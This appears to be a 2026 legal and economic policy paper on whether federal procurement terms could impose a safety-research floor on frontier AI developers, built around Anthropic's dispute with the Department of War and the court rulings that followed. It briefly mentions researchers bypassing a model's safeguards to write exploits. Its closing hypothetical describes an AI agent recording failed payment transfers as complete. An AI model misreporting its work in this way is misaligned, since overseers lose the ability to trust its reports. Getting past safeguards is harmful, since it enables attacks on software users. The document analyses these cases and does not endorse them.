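In the summer of 2026 the government obtained a promise about a developer's research resources without using a contract. On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

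The department withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to give the government access to frontier models before release and to provide "dedicated compute for joint research". The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic's promise of computing power comes closer to a safety research floor than anything in the June order or the Accord, because a floor could be measured partly in computing power. But Spencer Fane's account gives no amount or share, and the promise covers only research done jointly with the government, while a floor would also apply to work the company does alone. Anthropic's rivals did not make the same promise, so it does little to ease a developer's worry about falling behind competitors.

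The government also had a much stronger threat than a buyer normally has. Export controls had cut off all of Anthropic's customers from two of its models, whereas a company that refuses a contract term loses only its federal sales and any other business that depends on them.

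## Anthropic's exclusion by the Department of War

In February 2026, more than three months before the export controls, Anthropic refused a contract term that the Department of War wanted. The department could have bought AI from another supplier, but it chose supply-chain exclusion, which keeps a supplier's product out of federal systems and often out of other contractors' federal work. The dispute was about how the military may use a model, not research budgets, but it is the clearest recent example of what can happen when a frontier developer refuses a federal buyer's terms. Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about it.

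### The demand for "any lawful use"

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance and in July 2025 won a two-year defense agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions technically or see how the department used the model, so the limits existed only as contract terms.

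In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a department platform called GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another vendor. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in all its contracts for AI services.

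Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industries, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, GSA had removed Claude from its USAi platform, and the Treasury and the State Department were ending their use of Claude.

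Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers agencies' information technology more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit can review its use. Anthropic therefore filed cases in two courts on March 9.

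### The government's case

The government's first argument is that elected officials, and the commanders who answer to them, should decide how the military fights. Those officials make the laws on surveillance and the use of force, and a vendor that adds its own limits takes part in these decisions without answering to anyone. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, called this an "operational veto" in a memorandum supporting the designation. He later stated that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which an officer under fire might not have time to do.

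Michael also argued that the department could not rely on the product. AI models are hard to inspect and "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", he wrote, so a company that objected to a mission might alter or disable its model. The government said it distrusted Anthropic because Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

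In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in service and focused on the risk that the company would secretly alter a future version. Its lawyers said that ending Anthropic's contracts would not be enough, because Claude could still reach the department through subcontractors.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A company "may criticize the government and decline its business", he wrote, but the military has to know that an essential tool will be available for every lawful mission. That need is a strong reason for the department to buy from another company, and nobody disputed that it could. The courts had to decide whether the same need also justified excluding Anthropic from other companies' defense work.

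### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that its public statements about surveillance and autonomous weapons were protected speech and that the government had punished the company for making them. She relied mainly on what officials had written. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post.

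The government replied that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in force for two years while officials cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised its models, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. These actions are hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage its own software.

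She also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. In her view, Congress had hidden attacks in mind, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a deployed model. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new version before anyone used it.

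The department had skipped required steps as well. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth asserted that none were reasonably available but did not discuss any alternative. Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Judge Lin held that the government also owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted, because it had shown no emergency.

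Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. Judge Lin rejected outright only one of Anthropic's legal theories, that the President's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

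### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the determination to Anthropic's refusal, whereas Judge Lin traced it to the company's public statements.

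At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried that nobody could fully predict what Claude would do. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

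On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk under the statute (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The majority gave the department extra deference because the question involved national security.

The main disagreement was over the definition of a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 defines it as the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its operation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes each side's reading of those words. Katsas took "manipulate"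 to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires secrecy or a bad motive, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Henderson read the same text and the law's history and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable.

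Suppose a company licenses mapping software to the department under a contract that forbids using it to track journalists. The department's lawyers have read the condition, and the software has no hidden features. The company poses no supply-chain risk on Henderson's reading, but on the majority's reading, as she understood it, the company could pose one if it was able to cut off the software and the department thought the condition unreasonable.

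The wording gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests the others do not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general term in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary even though the statute describes the threats Congress had in mind.

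| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Open contract limits | Not a supply-chain risk | Can be a supply-chain risk |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Accepted | Rejected |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings differ partly because the two designations rest on different statutes. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, before the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government had argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions". But the statutes do not explain the disagreement over the Constitution, because Hegseth made both determinations on the same day and for much the same reasons. For now, the rulings appear to keep Claude out of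 the Department of War's systems while leaving Anthropic free to sell to civilian agencies.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. If the full court agrees to a rehearing, it will ordinarily vacate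 the panel's judgment, so Katsas's reading is provisional.

### Constitutional limits on contract conditions

Under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not use a contract or a grant to make someone give up a constitutional right. For a safety research floor, the main relevant right is freedom of speech under the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as individuals.

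In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing work because of their speech on matters of public concern. A Kansas county board had ended Keen Umbehr's trash-hauling contract after he had often criticized the board in public. Courts weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interests as a buyer. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. Judge Lin thought this balancing test did not apply to Anthropic, because a ban extending to other companies' private business went beyond what a buyer does, but that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

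A developer could therefore publish an essay calling a 10 percent floor foolish and keep its contract, as long as it met the floor. *Umbehr* would help a developer much less if it stayed at 3 percent, because the agency could say it was enforcing a term rather than punishing an opinion. Anthropic's case shows how hard it can be to tell which of these an agency is doing when a company refuses a term and explains why in public.

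In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition that reached outside the work the government was funding. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups worried that this would alienate some of the people they were trying to help. The Court reasoned that Congress can choose what its own program pays for, but cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the program.

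That distinction poses a problem for an entity-wide floor. If research counts as speech, the government would be using a contract to influence speech it does not pay for. Only a floor limited to research the agency ordered would avoid this problem.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) gives more support to a floor. Congress had denied certain federal funds to universities that gave military recruiters less access to students than other employers. Law schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and argued that hosting its recruiters would associate the schools with that policy. The justices who heard the case unanimously upheld the law. They reasoned that it regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, and that the schools could still criticize the policy. Because Congress could have required equal access directly, it could also make equal access a condition of funding.

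The funding condition in *FAIR* was also broad, since a whole university could lose federal money because of one law school. If dividing a research budget is conduct, like admitting a recruiter, *FAIR* suggests that Congress could require a minimum safety research share in federal contracts without violating the First Amendment. A president would still need authority under the Procurement Act to do the same.

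### Would directing research regulate speech?

Neither Judge Lin nor the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether directing a company's research would regulate its speech, and both answers are plausible.

The argument that a floor on safety research does not restrict a company's speech is that it regulates how the company uses its money, staff and computers, not what its researchers conclude. The company could still publish a paper arguing that its own safety program was a waste. Governments already require companies to do research. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can order a drug maker to study a medicine's risks after approving it, and courts do not generally treat that duty as a restriction on the company's speech. Research produces papers, but that does not settle the question, since much ordinary business conduct also produces documents.

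The argument that a floor on safety research would restrict speech is that research consists largely of asking questions and developing ideas. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech under the First Amendment. A floor would also depend on subject matter, since a study of how models deceive their users would count toward it but a study of how to make them faster would not. Courts are usually suspicious of rules that sort speech by subject. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which Judge Lin cited, the Court also said that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by targeting an organization's business relationships to suppress its speech.

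The "no" answer seems stronger for a simple percentage with a broad definition of safety research, because the company would keep control of its methods, conclusions and publications. The "yes" answer gets stronger as officials gain control over content. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal trial court struck down a contract term that required government approval before researchers could publish preliminary findings on an artificial heart. A floor with a similar approval requirement would be open to the same challenge, as would a floor that counted research on "ideological bias" only if the researchers started from the administration's view of what bias is.

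Even if research is speech, a court might uphold a floor that served an important enough purpose and restricted no more than necessary. The government would then need to show why it chose 10 percent and why testing finished models was not enough. This standard is much harder to meet than the nexus test presidents have usually faced.

### Exclusion as a way to enforce a floor

The exclusion covered defense contractors' use of Anthropic's products as well as Anthropic's own contracts with the department. Days after the designation, the department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts with defense companies. A contractor that had built Claude into a military system would have had to replace Claude. Debarment, by contrast, usually leaves contractors free to buy the debarred company's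 off-the-shelf products.

Customers whom the supply-chain laws did not affect also reacted. According to Judge Lin, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, although section 3252 does not let the Secretary of War exclude a company from civilian agencies' work. A public accusation from the military can thus make a developer lose business that the statute does not cover, on top of the billions of dollars Anthropic feared losing.

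A threat like this could make the hypothetical developer less willing to give up its federal contract. If refusing the floor also meant losing defense contractors and nervous private customers, moving $700 million a year to safety research might be cheaper. But the supply-chain laws are poorly suited to this use. Even on Katsas's reading, they require someone to be in a position to "manipulate" a product, and a company does not manipulate a product by spending 3 percent of its research budget on safety.

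The department could answer that a developer that studies its models too little cannot predict how they will behave. Katsas and Rao took unpredictability seriously, so they might consider the argument. However, both statutes require officials to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and in most cases the department could test the model instead.

The case also weakens the Institute for Law & AI's suggestion that contractors be forbidden to deal with companies that break safety conditions. Hegseth announced that kind of ban, but his lawyers declined to defend it. A president could try to impose a similar ban under the Procurement Act, which Hegseth did not rely on, but would have to overcome *Liberty Mutual*.

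### The same power against a developer's safety limits

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was a safety measure in the ordinary sense. The company had tested its model, concluded it was not reliable enough for a dangerous use, and declined to sell it for that use. The D.C. Circuit majority allowed the government to treat such a limit as a supply chain risk. Civilian buyers have also considered asking vendors to give up such limits. GSA's March draft would have licensed AI for any lawful government purpose.

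The exclusion creates a problem for a safety research floor. Developers that do more safety research will probably find more uses their models are not ready for. Under a floor, the government would require a developer to pay for that research, and the Department of War could then exclude the developer for acting on the results. A company that expected this might shift its safety budget from studying how models behave in combat to topics unlikely to produce unwelcome findings, such as protecting models from theft, and could still meet the 10 percent minimum.

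The government could reply that research and restrictions are separate. A developer could study autonomous weapons, give the department its findings and let commanders decide whether to accept the risk, much as an aircraft maker tells the air force a plane's limits without controlling its missions. This arrangement is reasonable when the buyer understands the warning and the main danger is that the weapon fails. It works less well for domestic surveillance, where the people at risk are not the buyer and Anthropic objected partly because the law had not caught up with the technology.

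## What AI developers would lose by refusing

A contract condition binds only companies that want the contract. Anthropic turned down the Department of War's terms although it stood to lose sales, and a developer could turn down a safety research floor too. Its decision would depend largely on whether federal business is worth more to it than the other research it would have to give up.

### What the government pays for AI

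In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the department can order much less. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could bring in about $100 million a year at most.

The civilian deals brought in almost no revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products for $1 per agency for a year under GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates one price for all agencies. Google charged 47 cents, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. GSA ended Anthropic's deal after the President's order in February 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. A developer that loses a contract at these prices loses no direct profit and saves the cost of running the model, though the companies presumably hoped for paid renewals.

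Anthropic's lawsuit gives a better idea of how large federal sales could become. In March 2026, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that the company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that he expected the business to grow to several billion dollars within five years.

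Anthropic's other sales are far larger. Its filing to go public shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At the third-quarter pace, $500 million is about 0.7 percent of a year's revenue.

### When a developer would accept

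A developer that cares only about money accepts a floor if:

direct federal profit + indirect value > d × (f − s) × R

R is the developer's annual research budget, s is the share it already spends on safety, and f is the share the contract requires. The developer therefore has to move (f − s) × R from other research to safety. It loses d dollars of value for each dollar it moves. If d is 0.5, moving $100 million costs it $50 million in future profit.

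The hypothetical developer's $10 billion research budget and 3 percent safety share are both assumptions. The budget is plausible for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is a rate of about $18 billion a year, some of which pays for running models for customers.

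Suppose this developer has the $500 million of public-sector revenue that Anthropic expected, instead of a $200 million contract. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, according to R&D World, that Anthropic keeps more than 70 percent of what it charges for running its models after paying to run them. This margin excludes research costs, which is appropriate here because the company pays for its research whether or not the government is a customer. At 70 percent, the direct federal profit is $350 million a year.

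The cost of the floor depends on f and d:

| Required share (f) | Money moved to safety | Cost if d = 0.25 | Cost if d = 0.5 | Cost if d = 1 | Cost if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 10% | $700 million | $175 million | $350 million | $700 million | $1.4 billion |
| 20% | $1.7 billion | $425 million | $850 million | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |

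Leaving indirect value aside, the developer accepts a 10 percent floor only if d is below 0.5. If d is 1, it accepts a floor of at most 6.5 percent. These limits also depend on the federal profit. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* puts Anthropic's margins at 44 percent, which would reduce the federal profit to $220 million and the break-even value of d to about 0.3. With the $200 million contract and a 70 percent margin, the break-even value is 0.2.

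Nobody appears to have measured d. It could be well below 1, because some safety research also improves the product. Customers will pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably. It could be above 1 if the projects the company gives up would have kept it ahead of its rivals.

The average loss per dollar moved to safety research, d, probably rises with the size of the floor. A profit-maximizing company will already fund safety projects until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. The first dollar it moves beyond that point costs it almost nothing, and each further dollar costs more. Suppose the loss on each additional dollar rises steadily, from zero at a 3 percent share to $1 at 10 percent. The average d for a 10 percent floor is then 0.5, and the floor costs $350 million. On the same assumption, a 5 percent floor costs only about $29 million, while a 20 percent floor costs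 about $2.1 billion. Developers would accept the terms much more readily if an agency started with a low floor.

This reasoning fits some developers better than others. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh the public benefit alongside its shareholders' financial interests, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It may already spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, in which case even a small increase would lower its profit. But it may also want the research done enough to accept a floor that loses it money.

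### Sales that depend on federal approval

A developer that refuses a floor could lose its own federal contracts and also the business of companies that sell its model to agencies or build it into products that agencies buy. Figma, which makes design software, used Claude for AI features in products it sells to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma warned investors in May that Anthropic's exclusion could hurt Figma's federal sales. A company in that position has a reason to switch to another model.

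Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated these effects in a court declaration, which The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces at length. If customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Department of War, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk. Revenue from defense contractors and similar customers could fall by 50 to 100 percent if they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their federal contracts. Rao expected the government's actions could cost Anthropic "multiple billions of dollars" across its whole business in 2026.

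Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, told the court that the partner that switched models for a Food and Drug Administration project had already cost the company more than $100 million in expected revenue. The dispute had also disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million and paused a $15 million contract, and one financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract. The total is about $300 million, although Anthropic may have recovered some of it later.

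If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, Anthropic would lose a total of $2.1 billion in profit at a 70 percent margin, including the profit from its direct federal sales. To avoid a loss that large, the hypothetical developer would accept a 10 percent floor for any d below 3.

That estimate is too high for an ordinary refusal. Anthropic's customers were reacting to an official accusation that the company endangered national security, whereas a developer that declined a research clause would only be ineligible for some contracts, which would give a bank little reason to avoid it. Anthropic also had an interest in describing large losses, since it was asking the court to stop them. If a quiet refusal caused a tenth of the indirect loss, the developer would lose a total of $525 million in profit, and it would accept the 10 percent floor only if d were below 0.75.

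The cloud platforms matter most because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are themselves large federal contractors. If the government only stopped buying Claude, those marketplaces could still sell it to everyone else. Forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic at all would threaten more than $30 billion a year in revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Anthropic would have good reason to accept any floor in the table. But Hegseth's ban of that kind had no statutory basis, and Anthropic told customers from the start that the designation could cover only the use of Claude in the department's contracts. The government's leverage over a developer therefore depends more on how far an exclusion can legally reach than on how much AI the government buys.

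### Anthropic's revenue after the exclusion

Anthropic's sales grew quickly after February 2026. That month, the company put its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $14 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) reports that the figure was above $30 billion by April 6, and that the number of business customers spending at least $1 million a year had doubled since the end of February. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* puts first-quarter revenue at $4.73 billion. Revenue rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter.

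Rao had also warned that investors might lose confidence and that Anthropic would then struggle to pay for computing power. Instead, the company raised $65 billion in late May. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that it now has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could do without $500 million of public-sector revenue for a very long time.

Rao's forecast may still have been right. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, and he was describing what would happen if the government's actions stood. By June, as Tillipman noted, a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and the President's order. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September may have restored some of the pressure. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using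 Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic's prospectus still warns investors that the company "may experience material revenue losses" because of government actions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of actual losses.

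The export controls of June 2026, which took two models away from every customer, had a more visible effect. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Touts 14-Fold Jump in Revenue for Would-Be Investors* reports that they helped slow Anthropic's revenue growth that month, though investors said business later recovered.

### Developers with more or less at stake

OpenAI's position is similar to Anthropic's. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Benzinga put its annualized revenue in 2026 at about $40 billion. If OpenAI spent half of its 2025 costs on research and 3 percent of that research budget on safety, both of which are assumptions, a 10 percent floor would require it to move $1.19 billion a year to safety research, whereas its Pentagon agreement is worth at most $200 million.

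Google has more federal business to lose, but also a larger research budget. Its parent, Alphabet, spent about $49 billion in 2024 on research and development for everything from chatbots to self-driving cars. Google also shares a Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle that has a ceiling of $9 billion. If the floor applied only to AI purchases, Google could refuse it and keep the cloud work. If the government put the floor into all its contracts, Google would risk losing both its AI sales to the government and the cloud work. But if the four companies split the full $9 billion equally over five years, Google would receive only $450 million a year.

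Meta would find refusal easiest. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and lets agencies use its Llama models for free, so it would lose almost nothing by refusing a procurement clause. It spent about $44 billion on research and development in 2024.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, launches astronauts and military satellites for the government. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) cites SpaceX's filing as an example of how government contractors discuss their dependence on the government with investors. Requiring a minimum safety research share in every federal contract would, in theory, give the government strong leverage over SpaceX. But to use it, the government would have to be willing to do without SpaceX's rockets.

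The condition is easiest to meet for companies with small research budgets. A firm that spends $100 million a year on research, 3 percent of it on safety, would have to move $7 million into safety to reach 10 percent. A federal contract worth $20 million a year would cover that even if d were 2. Such a firm would probably sign. But a floor is meant to change what the largest laboratories study, and they have the least to lose by refusing.

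### If one developer refuses and its rivals accept

The government can replace a single developer fairly easily. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A developer that refused a floor on its safety research share would lose its federal sales to competitors.

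A company that refused would also gain, because it could keep $700 million a year in research that makes its models more capable while each rival of similar size moved that amount into safety. If its private sales matched Anthropic's third-quarter pace, an increase of less than 1 percent would replace $500 million of lost federal revenue. Each dollar the other companies moved to meet the floor would put them further behind, and some might drop out when their contracts came up for renewal.

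So d depends partly on what other developers do. Suppose it is 0.5 if all of them accept and 1.5 if only one does. A developer with $350 million in federal profit would break even on a 10 percent floor in the first case. In the second, the floor would cost it $1.05 billion, and it would accept only if it could win most of its rivals' federal business as well. Agencies would then depend on one supplier, which OMB has told them to avoid. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow its own development only if the whole industry does. An agency could address that concern by having the floor take effect only after several leading developers had agreed to it.

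A refusal is hardest for the government to accept when the refusing company has the best model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos by mid-April 2026, less than two months after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. A developer that expects agencies to make such exceptions has less reason to fear losing its eligibility for federal contracts, so it will give up less research to keep it.

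## A safety research clause tested against the cases

The wording of the contract determines what a developer would have to give up. An agency could pay for particular safety work, refuse to buy from developers below a minimum safety share, or give extra credit to developers with a higher share.

### Three draft terms

A paid-work term (A) buys safety research on the model the agency is getting:

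> The Contractor shall carry out the safety research listed in the statement of work on the model it delivers, at the fixed price for each task. It shall record the staff time, computing power and results for each task and let the Government's evaluators inspect those records. It shall put this term into any subcontract for the listed research. The Government may withhold the price of a task until the Contractor completes it.

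An agency that uses a model to summarize disability claims could pay the developer $2 million to find out when the model leaves out evidence and fix the problem. The term covers only the company that does the work, and nobody has to calculate a share.

An eligibility term (B) sets a minimum for the whole research operation:

> An Offeror is eligible for award only if its research group devoted at least 10 percent of its AI research costs to safety research in its last fiscal year, counting computing power at market prices. The research group is the company that trained the offered model and every company under common control with it whose research contributes to that model or its successors. An officer of the group's parent company shall certify the share each year, attach an independent auditor's report, and keep the project records for six years. A reseller shall obtain these documents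 from the developer. A group below the minimum may compete for two more years if the agency head approves its plan to reach it.

The term could apply only to groups that spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past 12 months, the threshold that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. A group that fell below the minimum safety research share would lose its eligibility, and a knowingly false certification could lead to a False Claims Act case.

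A scoring term (C) leaves the choice to the bidder:

> The agency will award one point for every 2 percentage points of safety research share that the Offeror certifies for its research group, up to 5 of 100 points. An Offeror that certifies no share receives no points but remains eligible. The Offeror shall keep records that support its figure and obtain the same records from any outside developer of the model. If the Offeror wins the contract, it shall let an independent auditor examine these records. If the share later falls below the certified figure, the agency may decline to extend the contract.

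The hypothetical developer would get one point at its present 3 percent and five points at 10 percent.

The eligibility and scoring terms both need a definition of safety research. One option is to define it as research whose main purpose is to find, understand or reduce ways an AI system could cause serious harm. This definition would exclude the cost of running monitors on models already in use, as well as projects that also make models more capable.

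| Term or precedent | Legal basis | Reach | Ease of checking | Sanction | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Paid work | Agency's ordinary power to buy research | The contracted research | Easy | Withheld payment | Length of the contract |
| B: Eligibility | Presidential order or new statute | The whole research group | Hard | Ineligibility, False Claims Act | Until a president revokes the order or Congress repeals the statute |
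| C: Scoring | Terms of the solicitation | The whole research group, if it wants the points | Hard | Lost points or extension, False Claims Act | One competition at a time |
| Johnson's hiring order | Presidential order | The whole company | Moderate | Cancellation, debarment | 1965 to 2025 |
| Carter's price standards | Presidential order | All of a contractor's wages and prices | Moderate | Ineligibility for large contracts | 1978 to 1981 |
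| Defense cybersecurity clause | Defense regulation | Systems that hold protected data | Moderate | Lost awards, False Claims Act | In force, but outside audits paused in 2026 |
| Section 889 | Statute | The whole bidding company | Fairly easy | Ineligibility | In force since 2019 and 2020 |
| Chief executive's IR&D test | Statute and defense regulation | The contractor's own research | Easy | Less reimbursement | In the regulations since 2023 |
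| GSA's AI clause | Class deviation | Models that handle government data | Mixed | Suspension, removal costs | Since October 2026, with rulemaking to follow |

The company-wide rules that lasted either allowed missed targets or were simple to check. Contractors could miss a hiring goal under Johnson's order if they had tried to meet it, and an inspector can identify a Huawei router. The eligibility term would apply company-wide and set a strict number based on a disputed definition, a combination none of these precedents had. The scoring term raises the same disputes over the definition, but a company that dislikes the definition can give up the points. The paid-work term avoids these disputes because it doesn't apply to the developer's own research budget.

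### Does a low safety share make for a worse product?

An agency that subscribes to a frontier model depends on the developer's research program as well as on the current version, because the developer regularly replaces the model with a new version from the same program. Suppose the developer puts off studying why its agents sometimes report a failed task as complete. The version the agency tested rarely does this. Two versions later, an agent in the payments office starts recording failed transfers as complete, and by then the office has built its procedures around the product.

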